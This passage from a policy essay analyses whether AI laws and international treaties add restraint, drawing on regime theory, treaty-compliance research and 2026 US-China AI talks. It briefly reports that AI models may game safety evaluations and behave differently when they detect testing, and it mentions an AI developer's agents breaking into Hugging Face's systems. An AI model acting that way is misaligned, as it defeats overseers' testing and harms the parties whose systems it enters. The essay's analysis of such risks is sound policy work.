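### Safety staff who write reports

Few people understand how frontier models fail, and a law that requires many reports may take up their time. Suppose reports with no safety value occupy a fifth of the safety team in the example above, so that each month of delay removes less danger. The developer that bears all the harm would then wait 3.1 months instead of 2.8, which is more restraint if measured by delay, but the chance of an accident would be 1.8% instead of 1.4%.

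A rich company can hire people to write the reports or move staff from other work, as Anthropic did when it needed more people on security. Some paperwork also improves safety, because an engineer who has to explain how a test environment is sealed off may discover that it isn't. A legislature can limit the extra work by letting developers file one report for several regulators and by asking for records that a careful developer would keep anyway.

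Tests can also misdirect effort if a company learns to pass them without making its models safer. Dickens warned that evaluations give companies "an optimization target" and work badly when a model can tell that it is being tested. An outside evaluator would make the tests harder to game by changing them and examining how the model behaves in ordinary use. The evaluator would need expertise and access, which a law can require but may not provide.

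### Work that moves out of reach

Every rule leaves some developers, stages of work or countries uncovered. Customers can switch to a company outside the rule, a developer can keep its training run just below the threshold that triggers a duty, and a company that can't yet sell a model may use it more internally. These shifts can leave the public worse off even if every covered developer becomes more careful.

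Suppose the leading company's models carry a 5% chance of catastrophe and a less careful challenger's carry 15%. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning the race, the overall danger is about 6.2%. Suppose a law that covers only the leader then cuts the leader's risk to 2% but slows it so much that the two companies become equally likely to win. The overall danger rises to 8.5%. The law reduces the danger only if the leader keeps at least a 68% chance of winning. If the law covered both companies and brought each one's risk down to 2%, the overall danger would be 2% whichever company won.

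In that example, the law backfires because the challenger is much more reckless than the leader and the leader loses most of its advantage. Neither condition has to hold. A challenger that fears a catastrophe enough may slow down when the leader does, as in the trust game. Current laws also require too little to give a developer much reason to move its work.

The worry about other countries is strongest for long delays, which could give Chinese developers with openly available models time to catch up. But Dickens observed in June 2026 that American AI companies mostly faced pressure from one another, and a national law would cover all of them. Rules can also apply to sales, so a developer that trained its model abroad would still have to meet European requirements to sell it in Europe.

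Dickens considered a similar objection to export controls on AI chips, that they encourage other countries to build their own chip industries and so intensify the race later. He thought this argument was too clever, because making something harder does not usually make it easier. But controls could slow a foreign rival for several years and still leave it with a stronger industry afterwards. A reader replied to Dickens that the controls also damage relations between governments that may need to cooperate on AI.

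### Rules that protect the companies they bind

Established companies may want regulation because it keeps new competitors out. The classic statement of this idea is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which the FTC (2025) cited in a speech in Seoul on competition.

Ferguson, the FTC's chair, applied the idea to frontier AI at Georgetown University on 15 September 2026, days after Amodei had called for a slower pace and a narrow antitrust waiver. He said that companies asking for many new regulations wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if they also wanted an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Mondaq attributes the phrase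 "moat digging" to the same remarks.

Ferguson was already sceptical of AI regulation. In April he told senators that early, general rules like the EU's were "a recipe for killing innovation" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). His account of the market also suggests that any barrier protecting established developers from competition was still low. In August he said that competition between model developers was "pretty ferocious" and that building a competitive model seemed to be getting cheaper (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction.

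Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, also criticized Amodei's September plan, objecting to letting a small group of companies with shared commercial interests write the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the plan's request for an exemption a ruse.

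In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that everything Amodei proposed would benefit Anthropic. He was especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He argued that paying them as much as Anthropic's engineers would take money from funders with a stake in the company, while evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

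Karpf proposed government enforcement. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, likewise called the technology industry's self-regulation "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, as ABC News reported in *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Suspicion of incumbents therefore leads some critics to want fewer rules and others to want stricter ones.

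A rule can serve incumbents and still add restraint. In the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, a penalty that stopped the laggard from racing nearly doubled the leader's expected payoff and removed the danger. Keeping newcomers out can itself reduce corner-cutting, since extra rivals often increased the danger in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. But customers would probably pay more with fewer developers, and a barrier might keep out a developer more careful than the incumbents. Anthropic, for example, was a newcomer in 2021 and published the first safety framework two years later.

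Capture does reduce restraint when incumbents obtain a weak rule in place of a stricter one. AI Central, an opinion newsletter, argued that turning the White House Accord into law would let its six signatories write rules they already met, while smaller developers and those that publish their weights would have to pay to build the same internal controls. Such a law might add no restraint for the signatories, but it would add some at the smaller companies. It would reduce restraint overall if it also cancelled stronger duties, such as the independent audits that Illinois will require. A legislature can ease the burden on newcomers by exempting small companies, as California does from most of its duties. The exemption brings back some of the danger of displacement, though less if only large companies can build frontier models.

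One useful test is whether a proposal would bind the company making it. Amodei's November essay, published after Karpf wrote, proposed letting an agency block a model's training, internal use or release, even at Anthropic. That would be an odd proposal from a company trying to keep out competitors, unless it expected to influence where the agency set its thresholds.

### Do weak laws prevent stronger ones?

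A weak law could use up the political will for a better one. Once it has passed, legislators can say that they have dealt with AI, which Dickens called regulation fatigue. Campaigners have also spent time and money on it, which he called opportunity cost. He favours an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, so almost every law now in force is weak by his standard.

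He nevertheless concluded that such laws are worth having, mostly because of what they make possible later:

- Monitoring of developers and chips would tell a future regulator who can build the most capable systems.
- A standards body would give governments somewhere to place stronger powers.
- Published tests and protection for whistleblowers could expose a "warning shot", an incident frightening enough to make governments act.
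- Legislators who have passed one AI law might find the next one easier to support.

Dickens was least sure of the last of these. The most rigorous relevant research he found was a 1983 review of studies on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some suggested the opposite effect. Those studies are poor evidence about legislatures, where lobbyists and elections matter more than a wish to be consistent. Illinois's audits go further than California's earlier disclosure law. This looks like progress from weak laws to stronger ones, but growing public concern could explain both.

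The argument about warning shots has better support. The Hugging Face breach prompted the Lieu bill within weeks of becoming public. Probably no law required disclosure of the breach, so a clearer duty to report could bring the next such incident to legislators' attention even if the company involved would rather keep quiet.

Dickens pointed out that supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act did not displace a stronger bill, because neither was competing with one. His case for weak laws is therefore persuasive when the alternative is no law, but much less so when a legislature is choosing between a weak bill and a strong one.

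Overriding a stronger law reduces restraint more certainly than fatigue does. If a state requires a two-month wait and a new federal law replaces it with one month, a developer that would otherwise have released at once waits a month less. Federal officials have considered overriding state laws more broadly. The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur* described a House committee's text for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI models. In July 2026 the FTC argued in a proposed policy that federal regulation could override state requirements where the two conflict, and it criticised Colorado's AI law, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*.

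A single federal standard could still add restraint in states that have no AI law, and it would spare companies from complying with many different state laws. Congress can get both benefits without weakening stricter state laws if it overrides only less demanding ones, as Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would.

### Designing a rule that doesn't backfire

These effects depend mostly on choices that legislators make when they write a rule.

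| Choice | Negative effect more likely | Negative effect less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Only businesses that adapt or use a model | The maker, or both with a high enough minimum for the maker |
| Which developers it covers | The careful leader but not a reckless challenger | Every developer close to the frontier |
| Which stages it covers | Release only | Training and internal use as well |
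| Effect on lawsuits | Compliance protects a careless company | Liability continues |
| What developers have to show | Long reports and fixed tests | Working safeguards, with tests that evaluators can change |
| Who sets the standard | The companies, with no one able to reject it | A regulator that can demand more |
| Effect on other laws | Replaces stricter ones | Adds to them |

By these criteria, a law that wrote the White House Accord into statute, protected compliant companies from lawsuits and overrode the states would probably reduce restraint at the developers that now restrain themselves most. Amodei's proposed waiting period before developers can use a new model to help build its successors is much less likely to reduce restraint. It would cover every American frontier developer, apply to internal use and leave liability in place. Its main weakness is that development could move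 abroad, but that risk is small for a wait that would delay the next model by only a few weeks at the present pace of self-improvement.

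## What does regime theory say about rules that parties would follow anyway?

Unlike a company subject to a statute, a state can choose whether to be bound by a treaty. It can stay out, bargain for weaker terms or, usually, withdraw. A treaty's members are therefore likely to be the states that find it easiest to obey, which makes its effect even harder to measure than a statute's. Political scientists have argued about this for decades, mostly with evidence from trade, pollution, currencies and weapons. They use the term international regime for the rules, norms and procedures by which states coordinate on an issue. The trade regime, for example, includes tariff treaties and the meetings, staff and settled expectations that have grown up around them.

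### Why would a selfish state want rules?

States have no government above them to enforce their promises, so it isn't obvious why a state that cares only about itself would make any. The political scientist Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), used an example from economics to explore this question. Soot from a paint factory dirties the clothes that a laundry hangs outdoors. Drying them indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, while stopping the soot would cost the factory $10,000. If the laundry has a legal right to compensation, the factory will stop the soot to avoid paying. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can offer it, say, $15,000 to stop, and both gain. The economist Ronald Coase concluded that bargaining can remove the soot in either case, and that the legal rule affects only who pays.

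Coase's result depends on clear legal rights, full information and bargaining that costs nothing. World politics has none of these, so states may miss deals that would benefit all of them. Keohane argued that states create regimes to supply part of what is missing.

A regime makes bargaining easier. States agree on general rules once and apply them to many disputes, and they have a place to meet and a staff to prepare the meetings. Because a regime groups related issues, a state can give way on one in return for a concession on another. A regime also makes some deals less attractive. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, a state that discriminated against one trading partner broke a rule that mattered to all of them, and its partners could justify retaliating.

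A regime also provides information. A government cannot see whether its partner intends to keep a promise, just as the buyer of a used car cannot see its defects, and either may refuse a good deal for fear of a bad one. Common standards let governments judge one another's records, and an international staff can give every member the same facts. American officials often complained that their government leaked. Keohane thought this openness helped the United States convince its partners more easily than a secretive government could, because they could see for themselves how firmly American officials supported an agreement.

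A state's reputation matters more when information is better. A government that breaks one agreement may find it harder to get the next. Keohane therefore distinguished a state's "myopic self-interest", meaning its interest on one issue taken alone, from its interest once it counts the effects on other issues. For some years the United States followed postwar monetary rules that limited its freedom, but it broke them in August 1971.

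A state that obeys a trade rule purely out of self-interest might not obey it without the regime, because the regime may create part of that interest. If the regime ended, its staff would stop reporting violations and the state's partners would stop expecting compliance, so the state might raise its tariffs. An observer who asks only whether obedience serves the state's interest today will therefore underestimate what the regime adds.

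In the 1970s, for example, the United States often protected its industries while avoiding open breaches of GATT rules. Instead of imposing import quotas, it persuaded exporting countries to limit their own sales. This took laborious negotiations, gave up revenue that a quota would have kept in America, and often left loopholes through which imports kept rising. The rules did not stop protectionism, but the government accepted these drawbacks to avoid breaking them openly.

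Governments may also sign treaties to restrain themselves. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, reviewed research on governments that want free trade or a stable currency in the long run but expect to give in to pressure at home. A treaty lets them tell a domestic lobby that they have committed not to do what it wants. Such a government would like to follow the rule anyway but might fail to without the treaty.

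Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, compared regimes to contracts between parties that expect to go on dealing with each other and that often bend or renegotiate the terms. He did not think of regimes as weak world governments. In his later book, he warned that states can use a regime for narrow purposes, so a successful one need not make the world better off.

### Do states mostly comply?

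Many scholars of international law believe that states usually keep their agreements. The lawyer Abram Chayes and the former defence official Antonia Handler Chayes set out the most influential version of this view. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) treated the tendency to comply as a sensible starting assumption. They did not claim to have measured the overall rate of compliance, which they considered impossible. Simmons explained that calculating a rate would require counting all the occasions on which a state could have broken a rule, and nobody knows how to do that.

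They argued that states often break treaties without having decided that cheating would benefit them. The text may be vague, a poor country may lack the officials or money to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may take years to change. Some lapses are acceptable as long as overall compliance is good enough for the treaty's purpose. If they are right, punishment does little good because it doesn't clarify ambiguous clauses or train inspectors. It is better to settle disputes over meaning, offer technical and financial help, and make each state's conduct visible to the others.

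Chayes and Chayes cited Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, in which he found only forty interesting cases of an "inconvenient" commitment that raised a serious question of whether to comply. The number supports their view that deliberate violation is unusual. But it also suggests that most commitments required little that the United States did not already want to do, which would make its good record of compliance much less impressive.

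They also acknowledged that a treaty can fail even when every member complies. Members of the international whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. Simmons likewise distinguished compliance from effectiveness, which is whether the rule solves the problem. Depth is a third measure, the difference between what a treaty requires and what its members would have done without it. The whaling quotas might have made some fleets catch fewer whales than they wanted to, which would give the quotas some depth even though they didn't prevent the crash.

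### Easy music

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave the best-known reply to this optimism in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They accepted most of its facts, including that states usually comply with treaties and that punishment under treaties is rare, but denied that enforcement is therefore unimportant.

They illustrated the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The musicians in both districts make few mistakes, although hers rehearse 75% less, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. She can learn very little from counting mistakes unless she accounts for how hard the music is.

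States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break all the time. If they cannot enforce a demanding treaty, they tend to write an undemanding one and then obey it. High compliance and weak enforcement will therefore appear together even if no demanding treaty could survive without penalties.

Suppose a group of states could sign any of ten treaties, five of which would collapse without penalties. The states have no way to punish violations, so they sign only the other five and comply fully with those, without any enforcement. If a researcher saw this record and recommended signing the remaining five without penalties too, those treaties would collapse. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the way the states chose the treaties also determined the compliance rate.

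This argument needs a reason why deeper treaties should be harder to sustain. Downs and colleagues found it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### How depth creates temptation

Suppose two states decide in every round whether to comply with a treaty. If both comply, each receives *R*. If neither does, each receives *P*, the same as they would have without a treaty. A state that cheats while the other complies receives *T*, the largest payoff. Once either cheats, the other stops complying for good. Each state values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff now, where *δ* lies between 0 and 1.

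A state that keeps the treaty receives *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. One that cheats receives *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the treaty is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The table compares a shallow treaty with a deep one. The numbers are invented.

| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep it (*R*) | 3 | 6 |
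| One cheats while the other complies (*T*) | 3.2 | 12 |
| Neither keeps it (*P*) | 2 | 2 |
| Benefit of the treaty per round | 1 | 4 |
| Immediate gain from cheating | 0.2 | 6 |
| Lowest *δ* at which the treaty holds | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| Lowest *δ* if cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The deep treaty is four times as valuable to its members, but cheating on it yields thirty times as much. Without an outside penalty, two states that each have a *δ* of 0.5 will keep the shallow treaty and break the deep one. A penalty of 2 for the first violation, on top of the loss of cooperation, would be just enough to make them keep the deep treaty.

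Downs and colleagues showed the same pattern for tariffs. In their model, two states would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty, and they discount the future at 5% a period. To sustain a 5% tariff reduction, a state must be ready to punish a violation for two periods. Even the threat to end cooperation forever cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

The last row of the table gives some support to Chayes and Chayes. Inspection and open records can save an agreement without changing the penalty, because they help other states notice cheating sooner. But states also have to react to what they discover. If the victim went on cooperating, the cheat would receive *T* in every round and have no reason to stop.

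The formula also limits what Downs and colleagues can claim, because the absence of penalties does not prove that a rule merely records what its members were already doing. If even a single act of cheating brings no gain, *T* is no greater than *R* and the treaty holds at any *δ*. International rules for bank transfers or emergencies at sea work this way, since a state gains nothing by using a procedure that nobody else follows. Such a rule may greatly change a state's conduct without enforcement. The same applies to the trust games described earlier, in which each party prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

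States also have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that most problems could be solved by any of several treaties and that states disagree about which is best. He modeled bargaining and enforcement together and found that patience can hurt cooperation as well as help it. States that care about the future are less tempted to cheat, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with them for longer. A treaty that would be easy to enforce may therefore arrive late or never, so the lack of an agreement does not show that states would have broken it.

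### Depth and penalties in fifty environmental treaties

If Downs and colleagues are right, treaties that demand more should have stronger penalties. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) reported a test of this that he had done with two co-authors. They checked how violations were handled in the fifty multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten referred to specific sanctions, sanctioning procedures, fines or enforcement under domestic law.

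They then scored each treaty separately for enforcement and depth. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 would mean they rose together in a perfect straight line. The result is statistically significant at the 1% level, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result is weaker evidence than it appears because of how they measured depth. They estimated how much members' behaviour had changed between the signing of the treaty and recent published accounts, a method Downs called "admittedly crude". This counts every change after signing as an effect of the treaty, even those caused by new technology or a recession. It also measures what a treaty achieved instead of what it required. Suppose two treaties each require a 50% cut in pollution, but only one has fines. If members of the treaty with fines cut pollution by 50% and members of the other cut it by 5%, the method will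 score the second treaty as shallow, although both required the same cut.

The correlation is therefore consistent with at least three explanations. States may insist on penalties before they accept demanding terms, as Downs argued. Penalties may make treaties achieve more, whatever their terms. Or states that were already eager to cut pollution may accept penalties that they never expect to face, in which case enforcement would do little. The first two explanations count against the view that penalties are irrelevant, but the correlation alone is not enough to rule out the third.

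The low number of punishments doesn't show whether enforcement matters either. Downs observed that a penalty that deters everyone is never used, so its absence from the records can mean either that it works perfectly or that nobody needs it. States may also settle quietly because they know how a formal case would end, as defendants do when they accept a plea bargain.

The same fifty treaties offer some evidence on whether penalties deter states from joining. Some scholars recommend starting with a broad, undemanding agreement and letting discussion gradually persuade members to do more. Downs and his co-authors identified fourteen treaties of this kind and seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical stricter treaty achieved significantly more, even after they allowed for its smaller size, while nearly a third of the broader treaties seemed to have achieved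 nothing. Membership of the stricter treaties also grew by an average of 308%. But states did not adopt these designs at random. A few like-minded neighbours can agree on strict terms more easily than a hundred countries with different interests, and seven treaties are too few to separate the effect of a treaty's design from that of the problem it addressed.

### What happened when treaties became more demanding

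We can learn more by following a single regime as its rules get stricter. GATT had ambitious aims, but for years its dispute procedure was slow and gave the losing country a veto. The European Community broke the rules by subsidising oilseeds, the United States by limiting sugar imports and Japan by restricting beef. According to Downs and colleagues, governments did this mainly to satisfy interest groups at home, and few claimed to have misunderstood what their partners expected.

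When states reduced trade barriers much further in the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they also strengthened enforcement. A panel's ruling now takes effect unless every member rejects it. If the losing side neither stops the disputed practice nor offers compensation, the other side receives permission to retaliate. Downs thought the two changes were connected, because the history of the negotiations suggested that states would not have reached an agreement without the new procedure.

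GATT's weak penalties may have been deliberate. Political leaders knew that in a recession they might badly want to protect an industry, but they could not foresee when. They therefore preferred penalties high enough to discourage constant cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency. A rule with such penalties restrains its members in ordinary years but lets them break it when obeying it would hurt them most.

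The rules on oil pollution from ships are an even better comparison. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 states adopted a rule requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast, the water that steadies an empty ship, so that it no longer mixed with oil. The tanks cost money and left less room for cargo, yet the political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that compliance was almost perfect.

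Both sides of the debate cite this case as support. Compliance with the new rule was much easier to check, because anyone in port can see whether a ship has the right tanks, while a discharge on the open ocean is easy to hide. But the penalties also changed. A port could detain a tanker that lacked the required certificate, and a single day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine. Ports could impose this penalty because violations were visible, and it gave owners a reason to care whether they were caught.

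An older example of deliberate cheating comes from the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size and number of warships. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Some of the treaty's terms, such as "naval base", were vague, but navies knew how much their own ships weighed, so more technical help would not have prevented these violations. Without the treaty, though, the ships might have been even larger or more numerous.

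### Sulphur and ozone

Two of the most successful environmental treaties show how easily a researcher can mistake an existing trend for a treaty's effect. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 committed its members to cut their sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain, to 30% below the 1980 level by 1993. Every member complied, and together they cut emissions by more than half.

But emissions in Europe were also falling because countries were closing old factories and replacing coal with cleaner fuels. In 2005 the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared members with European countries that had stayed out, allowing for such differences between the two groups. They concluded that members had cut their emissions substantially, but that the protocol had made no discernible difference. Members also cut far more than they had promised, so the target was probably not what drove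 them.

The original Montreal Protocol of 1987, which aimed to protect the ozone layer, gave industrial countries until 1998 to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that the protocol had codified reductions that "polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". The economist Scott Barrett thought that it might not have brought the world substantially more benefit than countries would have achieved separately. Downs and colleagues, who cited both, added that most of the cuts came before ratification.

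There was also a commercial reason to expect voluntary cuts. According to Downs, the major American producers had responded quickly to evidence of the danger by developing substitutes. Large companies such as DuPont then had a strong incentive to lobby for a treaty eliminating the older chemicals.

The prospect of a treaty may have prompted some of the cuts made before ratification. Governments had been discussing ozone since the 1970s, and a company that expected a ban had good reason to look for a substitute early. The early verdicts also apply only to the treaty's original terms. From 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and the protocol restricts CFC trade with non-members. The stricter version, with its trade restrictions, may well have added restraint even if the first added little.

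### Do treaties constrain or screen?

The most careful argument about selection concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which bars members from restricting payments for ordinary trade without the Fund's approval. A country could join the IMF, keep its existing restrictions for a transitional period, and accept Article VIII when it chose. Countries accepted it in different years, so researchers can compare countries that had accepted it with those that had not.

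In a 2000 study, Simmons found that governments that had accepted the obligation were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she controlled for economic conditions that might make restrictions attractive. She concluded that the legal commitment itself influenced them. A government that had promised an open currency would damage its reputation with investors and other governments by breaking that promise.

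Jana von Stein challenged this conclusion in a 2005 article that asked whether treaties constrain members, by changing what they do, or screen them, by attracting those that would have behaved that way anyway. The IMF encouraged countries to accept Article VIII only after they had removed their restrictions and were confident that they would not need them again. The countries that accepted might therefore have differed from the rest in ways that economic statistics don't capture, such as the political will to keep their markets open. Von Stein used a statistical model that allowed for unobserved influences on both the decision to sign and later behaviour, and found that the commitment had little effect of its own.

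Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that the correction relied on strong assumptions. They used matching, which pairs each country that had accepted the obligation with a similar one that had not, and still found that the commitment reduced restrictions. But matching can only pair countries on characteristics that researchers can observe. There is still good reason to believe that Article VIII screened its members, but whether it also constrained them depends on how researchers estimate motives they cannot observe.

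Screening can be useful in itself. Suppose an investor cannot tell which of two governments will keep its currency open. If only the reliable one is willing to accept Article VIII, the investor can identify it and may lend to it more cheaply. The treaty has then changed the investor's behaviour without changing that government's policy on payments. By the same logic, a treaty that adds no restraint among its most willing members may still persuade a hesitant state to hold back, because that state can infer from their signatures whom it can trust. This works only if an unreliable state would lose by signing.

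### Arms control when it is needed

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power and interests of states, expect little from treaties. Simmons noted that even Hans Morgenthau, a realist, admitted that states had scrupulously observed international law in most instances. Morgenthau attributed their compliance to shared interests and the balance of power. Raymond Aron, another realist, wrote that "one does not judge international law by peaceful periods and secondary problems".

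Colin Gray applied this view to weapons in his 1992 book *House of Cards*. He argued that rivals need arms control most when they are likely to fight, but their hostility then makes agreement impossible. Once relations improve enough for them to agree, they no longer need the treaty. In the mid-1990s, John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* made the broader claim that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own.

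The Cold War record gives Gray some support. The first US-Soviet strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about the number the two countries had built or were building, but it allowed more missiles on submarines. The next, SALT II, required some reductions in launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues quoted the arms control expert Jozef Goldblat, who saw "a remarkable compatibility" between SALT II's limits and both countries' existing plans. The first START treaty, which cut the two countries' warheads by about 40%, came as the Cold War was ending.

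START is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its cuts were enormous compared with Soviet plans in the early 1980s, and it had no strong penalties, but the government that had made those plans soon ceased to exist. Downs and colleagues compared this to measuring NATO's effect by contrasting Germany's conduct during the Second World War with its conduct afterwards. One cannot credit a treaty with an earlier change in the political system.

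In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a different explanation of why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons. They argued that the main obstacle is monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to establish that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy plan an attack. When no form of inspection can verify compliance without creating that danger, the rivals keep arming, even if both would prefer a treaty. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

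If they are right, Gray's paradox has an exception, because better monitoring can make a treaty possible between states that still distrust each other. Reconnaissance satellites did this in the Cold War by letting each side count the other's missile launchers without sending inspectors onto its territory. The treaties that followed were shallow, so satellites evidently did not remove every obstacle. But hostile rivals did sign them, which Gray's argument does not easily explain.

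The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a harder test of the realist view because nuclear weapons are hardly a secondary problem. It forbids members without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Most members have obeyed, but many never wanted such weapons, and India, which did, refused to join. In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this by estimating how inclined each state was to join such treaties. They found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than their inclinations alone would predict. This suggests that the treaty restrained its members as well as attracting states that were already less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This finding depends on how well a state's record with other treaties reflects its interest in nuclear weapons, which governments have strong reasons to hide.

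### How to tell a constraint from a record

None of these studies observed what would have happened without the treaty. Each used an observable substitute, such as the earlier trend or the behaviour of outsiders, and most of the disputes are about whether that substitute was good enough. The literature suggests five comparisons.

| Comparison | The rule probably constrains if | It probably only records if | How the comparison can mislead |
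|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct before and after | Conduct breaks from the earlier trend | The trend continues | Parties may act early because they expect the rule |
| Members and similar outsiders | Members hold back more than outsiders with the same motives | Outsiders do the same | Nobody observes motives directly |
| Convenient and inconvenient times | Members obey when cheating would pay | They obey only while it costs them nothing | Such times are rare, and secret cheating is hard to find |
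| Terms and existing plans | The terms forbid something that a member had planned | The terms match its plans | States may inflate their plans before bargaining |
| Two rules on the same parties | They obey the rule that others can see and punish, and break the other | They obey whichever rule is cheaper | The rules may differ in several ways at once |

The first comparison is the easiest to make and the most likely to mislead. Comparing sulphur emissions in 1980 and 1993 would make the Helsinki Protocol look like a great success. A researcher should at least project the pre-protocol trend forward. Comparing parties with outsiders is better, but as the dispute over the IMF showed, the researcher must then explain why the outsiders stayed out.

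The tanker rules allow the last comparison, which is why they are such persuasive evidence. Selection is a poor explanation of the difference in compliance, because the same industry had widely ignored the limits on discharges. The rule that owners obeyed was not the cheaper one either, since it required them to buy equipment and carry less oil. They complied when port authorities could see a violation and detain the ship. Detection and punishment changed at the same time, so the case cannot separate their effects, but it is hard to believe that most owners would have fitted the required tanks anyway.

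## Would an international agreement change what states and developers do?

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither had promised to limit how its developers train or release models. Most frontier developers work in one of these two countries, so an agreement that restrained both would cover most frontier development.

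### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Washington that week, but they reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The talks did produce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

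Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions only keeping AI under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump also promised "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of them.

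Neither government has agreed to slow down. In September Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Two months later he was open to "moderate regulations", but not to any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). The same article quotes Bessent as saying that America "must stay ahead".

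Beijing criticized Amodei's September plan, which called for cooperation with China but also for continued limits on its access to advanced chips. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the plan a Cold War playbook. The complaint has some substance, because China would accept a slower pace while staying short of chips, giving up much of its chance to catch up in return for only a lower risk of catastrophe.

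### Do these steps add restraint?

The incident channel doesn't require anyone to delay a model, but it could change what a government does after an accident. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the US government would want to explain quickly that this was not a deliberate attack. A government needs no threat of a penalty to pass on a warning that serves its own interests. But a government that would rather hide an embarrassing failure can choose not to use the channel.

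In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding on military AI extends that idea to other operations. It adds restraint only if one side would otherwise have let AI launch a major operation on its own. Neither has announced such a plan, but both militaries are automating. The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies.

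Both governments would therefore be most tempted to break this understanding in a war, when waiting for human approval would slow them down. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also haven't defined a major operation or said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, so a government could automate most of its decisions and still claim to comply.

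Nothing the two governments have announced requires either of them to postpone a training run or a release. The dialogue may help prepare for an agreement that does, because governments that have already compared their safety tests will find it easier to agree on a common test.

### Is a race against a state's own interests?

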